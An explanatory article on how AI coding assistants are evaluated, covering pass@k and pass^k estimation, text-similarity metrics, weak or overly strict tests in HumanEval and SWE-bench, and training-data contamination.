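# Pass@k, benchmark scores and the real value of AI coding assistants

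## Coding assistants and the two ways of scoring them

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes code for a software developer using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce more of the same. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the first widely used assistant was GitHub Copilot. The code-hosting company GitHub launched it in June 2022. Many others have followed, and people who build or buy them usually rank them by automatic scores. One common score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated solutions to a task passes all its tests. Developers and their employers have a broader goal, which is to get good software for less time and money. How closely the scores match that goal depends on the work that surrounds a piece of code.

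### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The shop's code contains the line `if total > 50:` ("more than 50") where the developer should have written `if total >= 50:` ("50 or more"). The fix adds a single character, but making it involves much more work than typing that character.

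Demirer and colleagues describe the usual sequence. A repository holds the project's files and their history. Someone reports the problem as an issue, an entry in the project's to-do list. A developer opens a branch (a separate line of work that leaves everyone else's copy alone), edits the file, and records the edit as a commit, a labelled step that the team can later reverse. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for the project's main branch. Colleagues comment on it line by line, automated checks run, and the developer answers objections with further commits, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. Once the reviewers are satisfied and the required checks pass, someone merges the change, which makes it part of the project. Users may not notice the change until the team puts out a release, which GitHub's *About releases* defines as a version of the software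 packaged for a wider audience. A shop, for example, would load the new version onto its web servers.

Many of the automated checks are unit tests. A unit test is a few lines of code that run one small part of a program on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For the delivery rule, a developer might write three tests: an order of 49.99 pays for delivery, an order of 60 does not, and an order of 50 does not. With the bug, the first two pass and the third fails. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. The shop presumably had no test at exactly 50, or the team would have caught the bug before the customer did.

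### One bug, three kinds of assistant

Autocomplete proposes code at the cursor as the developer types. Our developer has to find the faulty line on her own. She deletes the comparison and pauses, which triggers a suggestion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe how the Copilot of that year sent part of the existing code to the model and displayed its continuation in the editor. She reads the suggestion and either accepts it with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. To steer the model, she can first write a comment such as "free delivery from 50 euros upward", which Mozannar and colleagues call prompt crafting. She can also accept a suggestion now and check it later, or edit it if it is nearly right. She still has to run the tests, commit the change and open the pull request herself.

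*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes a newer kind of autocomplete that proposes edits at the cursor, a few lines away, or in another file. After she accepts the corrected comparison, the editor might offer the same correction in the code that prints the invoice.

With a chat assistant, the developer pastes the customer's complaint and the suspect code into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The assistant replies with an explanation and a corrected version of the code. If the chat runs outside her editor, she copies the code back by hand and fixes whatever the model got wrong because it didn't have the surrounding files. Copilot and the code editor Cursor both added built-in chat in September 2023, according to Demirer and colleagues, which saves her some of the copying. She still runs the tests, and if one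 fails, she goes back to the chat with the error message. She again writes the pull request herself.

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and works through a task over many steps. The developer now writes something like "orders of exactly 50 euros should get free delivery; fix this and add a test". *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the loop that follows in Microsoft's widely used editor. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the request, an outline of the project and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with text that names a tool, such as a code search for "delivery". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. In later rounds, the harness opens the file, replaces the line and runs the tests, and it may replace the line again if a test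 fails. The loop can end when the model replies without calling a tool, when the number of tool calls reaches the harness's cap, or when the developer cancels between rounds.

She may now have to approve some steps. GitHub's documentation for Copilot mentions running commands on her machine and merging a pull request as actions that typically need a person's consent. She also monitors the agent's work. Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they stepped in mainly when an agent left the intent or scope of the task, as ours would if it began to rewrite the whole checkout page. Other agents run on a remote computer without supervision. The developer assigns the issue to the agent much as she would to a colleague, does other work, and returns to a draft pull request. She reads the change, then merges it or asks for revisions. Many products now offer all three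 forms, and an agent such as OpenAI's Codex can run with or without her supervision.

A developer types less with an agent than with autocomplete, but she has no less to read, because she has to judge a change that she didn't write and whose reasoning she may not have followed.

### What a benchmark task looks like

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, so that anyone can put several assistants through the same exercise. HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released from OpenAI, consists of 164 hand-written problems in the programming language Python. Each gives the model the opening of a function, a small named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result, along with a description of what the function should do. One of the easy ones calls for a function that adds 1 to every number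 in a list, and the description includes an example: `[1, 2, 3]` should become `[2, 3, 4]`. The model has to supply the rest, which in this case is one line:

`return [i + 1 for i in l]`

A grading program then runs the finished function against unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, and counts the solution as correct only if it passes them all. Code that does what its tests check is called functionally correct. Chen and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that developers judge code the same way, since a team usually accepts new code into a project only after it passes tests. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a pull request also has to get past reviewers.

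SWE-bench comes closer to the shop's situation. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changed about 33.

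*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the grading of a 500-task subset that human annotators vetted. The model doesn't see the reference patch (the human-written change that solved the task in the original project) or the tests that came with it. If the delivery bug were a task of this kind, the model would get the customer's complaint and the shop's code. To resolve the task, its patch would have to make the hidden test at 50 go from failing to passing, and the tests at 49.99 and 60 would have to keep passing to show that the patch had broken nothing else. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and no one has to read the patches to calculate it.

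### Offline and online metrics

HumanEval and SWE-bench both yield offline metrics, which are scores on a fixed set of tasks with no developer using the tool. Online metrics are measured while developers use the tool in their work. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (Borst and Sobernig, 2026) gives the example of acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. It also distinguishes user studies, in which people use the tool on tasks set by a researcher, often in a laboratory. A randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, can use either set tasks or the developers' ordinary work.

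An offline test is cheap, and a team can repeat it on the same tasks for every new model, but it leaves out the developer's asking, reading and second thoughts in the story above. Online measurement includes these under real conditions, but it is slow, costly and hard to repeat, and a company can record far less at a working developer's desk than in a laboratory. Usage logs can also mislead because people who like a tool may use it for different tasks. Companies therefore run A/B tests, a form of randomised trial that assigns users to version A or version B by chance.

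Makers of assistants generally use both. For Copilot's autocomplete, GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists the rate at which code builds and passes its tests as an offline measure. Its online measures include acceptance rate, latency (the delay between a request and a usable response), and the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

Offline evaluation can include more than unit tests. One of the offline suites in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's proposal with suggestions that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad. Part of that suite checks only whether the model refrains from making an unwanted suggestion, which no unit test would detect. An online metric, in turn, doesn't necessarily measure how useful the tool is to developers. For example, a developer can accept a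 suggestion with a keypress and delete the line a minute later.

### What exactly receives the score

As Kasper points out, a language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness to turn that text into edits and commands. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and the model together. In the original SWE-bench runs, Jimenez and colleagues used a simple search program to choose which files went into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch from those. Later runs commonly use an agent that looks for the files itself. Scores from the two set-ups are for the same tasks but largely different systems, even when both are reported as a model's SWE-bench score.

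Measuring the effect of a harness requires keeping the model the same. GitHub does this by running one model on the same tasks through both Copilot's harness and the model maker's own harness. Testing several models in one harness is a less controlled comparison, because VS Code gives different models different instructions and editing tools.

Besides the model and harness, a product includes the screen where a suggestion appears, when it appears, the approvals it requires and the price. Whether an ignored suggestion reappears is a product decision that Microsoft's engineers can change without changing the model. Organisations buy products, but the published rankings mostly cover models, or pairs of model and harness.

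### Developer value

Developer value here means the time and effort saved on finished work of equal quality, minus the time and effort spent on prompting, waiting, checking and repair, and minus the price of the tool. Demirer and colleagues similarly separate the money spent running the model from the time spent on prompting, configuration and review.

Suppose the delivery bug takes 30 minutes to fix by hand, from reading the issue to opening the pull request. With an agent, the developer spends 3 minutes writing the request, 10 checking the change and 5 fixing a badly written test. The agent runs for 8 minutes, during which she answers email. Her active human time, the time she spends on the task excluding other work done while the tool runs, is 18 minutes. She therefore saves 12 minutes, and the net benefit is the value of that time minus the price of the run. If she had watched the agent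 instead of answering email, she would have saved only 4 minutes.

The words "of equal quality" matter because a patch can pass every test and still be flawed. Suppose the agent had changed the line to `if total > 49.99:`. All three tests would pass, and a benchmark would record a success. But an order discounted to 49.995 euros would now get free delivery, and the next developer to read the line would have to guess why the threshold is 49.99. A careful reviewer would send the patch back, and the minutes spent redoing it count toward the sum.

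When does switching to an assistant that resolves more benchmark tasks give developers more finished work for their time and money? There is good reason to expect some connection, because somebody has to repair a patch that fails its tests. But Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes agent output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer using it. A higher score may not lead to more finished work if the tests are faulty or the model met the answers in its training data, because the score is then wrong about the code. Even when the score is right about the code, developers can lose the time they save in writing to waiting, checking and review.

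## What pass@k and text-similarity scores compute

An assistant given the delivery bug twice may fix it once and fail once, because a language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random. Anyone who reports a benchmark score therefore has to decide how many attempts the assistant gets at each task and whether one success is enough. Pass@k requires at least one success in k attempts, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. An older family of scores compares the text of the code with a human's version, without running it.

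### From a search budget to pass@k

Pass@k descends from a measure that limited how many candidate programs a search could try. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for turning pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary words, into working C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search program tried combinations of them. Compiling a combination and running it on public tests used up one trial. The system then submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The main measure, "success rate at B", was the share of programs the system got right within B trials. It rose from about 25% for the most probable translation to 44.7% for the best search method with 100 trials.

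Chen and colleagues kept the repeated attempts but dropped the need to choose one as the final answer. They used pass@k, a metric they credit to Kulal and colleagues, which counts a problem as solved if any of k generated programs passes the tests. Their model, Codex (a name OpenAI now uses for its coding agent), solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

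### Estimating it from a batch of samples

The direct way to measure pass@5 is to generate five programs per task and check whether any of them passes. This gives only one yes or no per task, and repeating the test can give a rather different score. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per task and calculated pass@k from all of them, for values of k up to 100.

Their formula is easiest to see as a matter of drawing cards. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given task passes. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the true pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator doesn't know p, but she has n samples, of which c passed. Suppose she draws k of them at random without putting any back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The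 share of draws with at least one pass is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this number over all tasks. If fewer than k samples failed, every draw includes a pass and the formula gives 1.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. This one is unbiased because any k of the n samples are themselves k independent attempts, so each possible draw has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of passes equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). Multiplying this by the failure term, C(n − i, k) / C(n, k), changes the coefficient C(n, i) into C(n − k, i), and (1 − p)^k then factors out of the sum over i. The remaining terms are the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, which add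 up to 1, so the failure term averages (1 − p)^k.

If 5 of a task's 20 samples passed, pass@1 is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, the plain success rate. For pass@5, the chance of drawing five failures in a row is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16, or about 0.194, so pass@5 is about 0.806. Multiplying fractions avoids the enormous numbers that the formula produces when n is 200, and the script that Chen and colleagues published works similarly.

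The "plug-in" estimate puts the observed success rate straight into the formula for the true value, which gives 1 − (1 − 5/20)^5, or about 0.763. The estimate is too low on average because the formula treats each sample as if it were put back before the next draw, so the same failure can turn up twice. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator takes two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. Both samples fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The plug-in formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75.

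The plug-in error shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remains even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who used the shortcut could therefore raise a model's score just by taking more samples. Sample counts differ in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through an online service. At k = 1 the two formulas agree, so a small n adds noise but no bias to the pass@1 scores that most model makers publish.

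### Temperature

Pass@k also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable next piece of text. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle writes the same program every time, so its programs for a given task either all pass or all fail, and pass@100 equals pass@1. A higher temperature produces more varied programs. More of them are wrong, but on a task the model usually fails, at least one is more likely to be correct.

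Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. They also tested the autocomplete product Tabnine, which scored 2.6% on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.4 and 7.6% on pass@100 at 0.8. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures, while a developer who installs a product usually gets the temperature its maker chose.

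### How the ranking can flip

Suppose assistant A solves each task with probability 0.5, while assistant B solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and never solves the other half. The table gives pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 (the probability that five independent attempts all succeed).

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| pass^5 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

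A is slightly ahead on one attempt, far ahead if one success in five attempts is enough, and far behind if all five must succeed. On pass^k, B overtakes A at k = 2, with a score of about 0.41 against 0.25. Neither assistant is better in general. A suits a developer who has good tests and can retry easily, while B suits one who can learn which half of her work it handles and do the rest herself.

The example also shows why the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Someone who calculated 1 − 0.55^5 from B's overall pass@1 of 0.45 would expect a pass@5 of 0.95, nearly twice the true figure. Readers can't work out pass@5 from a published pass@1 alone, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks.

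Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that almost any system looks good at a large enough k. Brooker gives the example of a twenty-sided die that passes when it rolls a 20. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, although it succeeds on only 5% of rolls. Brooker thinks people who use agents are much less forgiving, and that pass^k is closer to how they judge.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to apply the same refund policy correctly for every customer. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of draws that contain only passes. The best model tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of simulated shop conversations, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8). The actual figure was much higher because the model's successes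 were uneven, as B's are. It handled some requests nearly every time and others rarely.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks, with three trials of each. The tasks involved answering questions about a project, writing tests for it or restructuring its code. A language model also graded the work against an expert's checklist. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own harness scored 43.5% on pass@1 and 29.2% on pass^3, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's harness scored 41.9% and 29.2%. Two lower-scoring systems were nearly equal on pass@1, the usual score, but differed considerably on pass^3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's harness scored 31.6% on pass@1 and 14.4% on pass^3, while Claude Opus 4.6 in a minimal harness scored 31.8% and 21.1%.

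A low pass^k matters because a developer who can't predict whether an agent will succeed has to check everything it does. It isn't a direct measure of lost work, since developers seldom submit the same bug three times. Reliability matters in long jobs too, because every step has to work. Kulal and colleagues found that their model's top translation of a single line was right 84 to 87% of the time, but programs assembled from the top translations worked only 18% of the time on one test set and 31% on the other.

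*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. An agent scores 1 if it solves the same tasks every time. By this measure, GPT-5.4 would score 0.67 on SWE Atlas and Sonnet 4.6 0.46. The ratio is useful only alongside pass@1, because an agent that always solved the same one task in a hundred would also score 1.

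### Who picks the passing program

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of evaluating the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A developer using autocomplete has no such oracle, because there are usually no tests for a line she hasn't finished typing. The editor also has to pick a single suggestion to avoid overwhelming her.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured how much the solve rate falls when there are no tests to pick the correct sample. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples when the tests were used to pick among them. Without using the tests, picking the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) solved 44.5%. The gain over one sample was about a sixth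 of the gain from picking with tests.

In the delivery bug example, an agent might produce five patches, each with a 0.25 chance of being right. If the developer has already written the test for an order of exactly 50 euros, the agent can run it on all five and hand over one that passes. This works about 76% of the time, and she then has only one patch to read. If she has only the tests at 49.99 and 60, they can't separate a good patch from a bad one, because they pass even on the original faulty line. She then has to read patches until she finds one that works or runs out, which takes about three readings on average. At 10 minutes each, as in the earlier example, that takes about 30 minutes, as long as fixing the bug by hand, and about one time in four she finds that all five are wrong.

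Brooker accepts a k above 1 where tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person is in the loop. Coding meets these conditions more often than most work does, because tests can exist before the code and an agent can run them. Anthropic is still most interested in pass@1 for coding, where people usually want the solution on the first try.

Agents now do much of the choosing between attempts themselves. An agent that runs the project's tests, sees a failure and tries again has made several attempts before it hands over one patch, but a benchmark records the outcome as pass@1. *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a system that generates code, runs it on public tests and starts over until the code passes or the system reaches a set number of rounds. They report pass@1 because, they write, developers usually consider only a single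 output. This resembles SPoC, where the search could fail many times but had to submit one program at the end. For a tool that chooses its own output, pass@1 is also a fairer test than pass@k, provided the tool doesn't choose using the same tests that grade it.

### The case for many samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) makes the best case for a large k. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. In several other tests, the share of solved problems also kept growing as the number of samples rose into the thousands.

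But the 56% relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to find a good patch among the 250, and a team with an open bug doesn't have such tests yet. The figure is realistic for work that can be checked automatically, such as rewriting a slow function whose old version can supply the right answer for any input. Where no automatic checker existed, *Large Language Monkeys* found that the usual substitutes, majority voting among the answers and scoring by a second model, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

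An unreliable checker does more damage on hard tasks. Suppose the tests accept every correct patch but also accept 5% of the wrong ones. If a quarter of the generated patches are correct, then 87% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 1 patch in 100 is correct, that falls to 17%, and generating more patches doesn't raise it, because the numbers of correct and wrong patches accepted grow in the same proportion. Benchmark tests also accept some wrong patches and record them as passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computing effort between generating and checking, recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model that generates the answers changes. It also warns against assuming that a majority vote among judges will be correct.

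Selection without tests has improved a good deal since 2021. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes the common practice of evaluating agents by pass@k when developers apply only one patch. Its method, PatchFusion, compares and combines evidence from a pool of candidate patches for the same bug to produce one patch, without using test results. It solved 426 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 30 more than the best single source of patches and 96.2% of the roughly 443 that the candidates made it possible to solve. It therefore captured nearly two thirds of the available gain, compared with a sixth for the probability rule in 2021. The comparison is loose because these pools came from agents that already solved most of the tasks, but relying on the developer is no longer the only way to arrive at a single patch when tests are missing.

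### Telling a real difference from luck

Small gaps between scores often mean nothing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, ran each of 17 tasks five times with six models in two harnesses. The best pass^3 was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in the OpenHands harness, against 77.1% for the same model in the other harness. With five runs per task, a task that passes four times adds 0.4 to the pass^3 total (its pass@3 is 1), and one that passes three times adds 0.1. That difference of 0.3 equals the whole gap between the two harnesses, so one extra successful run out of 85 could explain it.

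*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a prior assumption about the success rate and updates it with each result. If the evaluator first treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then c passes in n samples give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). For 5 passes in 20, that is 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the true rate could easily be 0.15 or 0.4. The estimates for all tasks combine into one score with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Under the paper's rule, evaluators declare no winner when two scores' intervals overlap.

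Ranking two models with similar success rates can take many attempts. In a simulation, two imaginary models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the estimate ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts. On SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 scored 43.5% and 41.9% with three attempts per task. Each score has a margin of about 3.3 points, so the models are tied under the overlap rule.

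With the even starting assumption, the Bayesian estimate ranks models in exactly the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1, so it adds an interval but doesn't improve the ranking. Hariri and colleagues also report that their method settled on the correct order with fewer attempts than pass@k did. However, for real models they defined the correct order by average accuracy over 80 attempts, which favours a method equivalent to average accuracy. In their simulation every measure eventually produced the same ranking, but this needn't happen in general. Pass@1 and pass^5 would rank assistants A and B differently however much data was collected. Their real data also came from mathematics competitions. The case for printing an interval doesn't depend on any of these results and applies to pass@k as much as to pass@1.

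### Scoring code by its resemblance to a reference

All the measures described so far require running the code. Before 2021, researchers more often compared the code's text with a reference solution. Many evaluations of autocomplete still do, because the comparison requires few resources and no tests.

Exact match gives credit only if the two texts are identical. Edit similarity gives partial credit based on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A common version divides this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1.

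The delivery bug shows both going wrong. Suppose the reference is `if total >= 50:`, one assistant writes `if not total < 50:`, which is clumsy but means the same thing, and another leaves the bug unchanged.

| Generated line | Correct? | Exact match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if not total < 50:` | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| `if total > 50:` | no | 0 | 0.93 |

Exact match gives the working line and the bug the same score. Edit similarity gives the bug a higher score, because the bug is one character edit away from the reference and the working line is six. Kulal and colleagues had the same problem with `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value. They therefore judged each translated line by putting it into the reference program and running the tests.

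BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference text. Chen and colleagues calculated it for all their Codex samples. On the four problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to adapt BLEU to code. It averages four parts: the ordinary BLEU score, a version that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, the overlap between the two programs' grammatical structures, and the overlap in how values pass from one variable to another. Renaming a variable can lower CodeBLEU less than BLEU, because the structure stays the same. But the working line above still can't score higher than the buggy line on any of the four parts. The buggy line has the same grammatical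 structure as the reference and shares four of its five tokens with it. The working line has an extra `not`, which changes the structure, and shares four of its six tokens. Values move in the same way in all three lines.

Correct work can also look very different from the reference on larger tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues compared successful patches in SWE Atlas with the human originals to see whether the models had memorised them. On restructuring tasks, the average text similarity was 0.68 for Opus 4.6 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical. On test-writing tasks, successful submissions averaged between 0.14 and 0.18, so grading by similarity would have failed nearly all of them.

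There is still an argument for edit similarity, because developers accept suggestions that are only roughly right and then edit them, as Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Codev-Bench*. The distance between a suggestion and the finished text therefore gives some indication of how much work remains, whereas pass@1 gives no credit for a nearly right suggestion. They found that several models wrote good code but then failed to stop, so their suggestions failed the tests even where a developer could have kept the beginning and deleted the rest.

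Their benchmark has 296 blocks of code from 10 Python projects, and they tested 16 models on it in four situations. For each situation, they calculated the correlation between pass@1 and edit similarity across the models. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the model has to do | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Write a whole missing block | 0.793 |
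| Finish part of a block, or recognise that it is complete | 0.991 |
| Write code when the text after the cursor is missing | 0.529 |
| Write a whole block with similar functions from the project as hints | 0.822 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that edit similarity in most cases doesn't objectively reflect the quality of a completion. Their results support a weaker claim. Correlations around 0.8 mean that the two scores usually rank strong models above weak ones, though they may rank models of similar strength differently. The low figure of 0.529 comes from a setting where no model passed more than 8% of the tests, so pass@1 could do little to distinguish them. Pan and colleagues also compared averages for whole models, which can correlate well even when the two scores differ on many individual completions, as they do on the delivery bug. The comparison didn't include programmers' own ratings,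 so it doesn't show how well edit similarity matches them.

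## Faulty tests and leaked answers in coding benchmarks

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k all start from a list of passes and failures, and none of the formulas can correct a wrong entry in that list. An entry can be wrong because the tests are weak enough to pass incorrect code or strict enough to fail correct code. Even a correct pass can be misleading, because the model may have seen the answer before.

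### Weak tests and strict tests

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a solution that sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't keep its contents in order. The solution passed HumanEval's tests because the numbers in their small examples happened to come out sorted anyway. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that it failed when given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1.

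OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. The task is to resolve an issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, by making its diagram generator show the types that programmers have written beside their variables. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. A patch that produces the right diagram but names the function differently fails with an import error before any test checks the diagram.

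Researchers identified weak tests first. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark. For each of HumanEval's 164 problems, they asked ChatGPT for about 30 tricky inputs. A program then varied these, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus compared each model's output with that of a reference solution, so nobody had to write down the expected answers. By their count, the average rose from 9.6 tests per problem to 764.

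GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the extended benchmark, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop with random sampling was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. A larger drop at k = 100 makes sense, because with more samples it is more likely that at least one wrong program passes the original tests. Most of the new tests were redundant. A selection of about 16 per problem lowered GPT-4's pass@1 to 78.0%, nearly as much as the full set did, so HumanEval had mainly lacked the right tests.

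Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December because it is missing a pair of brackets.

SWE-bench has weak tests too, although they come from real projects. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly recorded as passes.

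### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to fix SWE-bench by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. In one such task, from the mathematics library sympy,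 a pull request had fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the model received the text of only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among the 362 unaudited tasks, because o3 kept passing those. Weak tests could be at least as common there, and an audit that starts from failures won't find them.

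In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks in the whole set were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Their estimate is lower than OpenAI's count, but both found faults in the tasks that strong models fail. The benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models improve. A model that scores 80.9% has about 95 tasks left to solve, and these probably include many of the 82 faulty ones.

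### How answers get into the training data

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included a remark that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. This suggests contamination, which means that benchmark tasks or answers were in the model's training data.

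Public code can contaminate a benchmark even if nobody trains on the benchmark itself. Model makers collect this code and prefer recent copies, so that their models learn the current version of each project. A bug fix from 2019 is usually still in the project years later, so a recent copy includes the answer. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than 85% of the projects they draw on appear in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, and more than half of the fixes were still in place.

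The simplest way to detect contamination is to ask the model. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, trying different approaches over 15 turns, while a judge model checked the answers for details that the questions hadn't revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing, because the hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the fix from that. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time outside it, so some apparent recall is informed guessing.

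Questioning a model can show that it remembers an answer, but it doesn't measure how much the memory adds to the score. Wu and colleagues estimated this by removing the tasks whose answers a model had probably seen. First, they showed the model pieces of a project's code that stopped just before a word that was rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. If the model supplied the word far more often than chance would predict, the project was probably in its training data. They then checked whether the benchmark's fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff, by comparing the code or running the tests.

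With the suspect tasks removed, the top ten systems' scores on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. In SWE-bench Verified, "medium" means one to four hours of work. Brand and Denain put only 8% of the tasks in that group, or about 40 before any filtering, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

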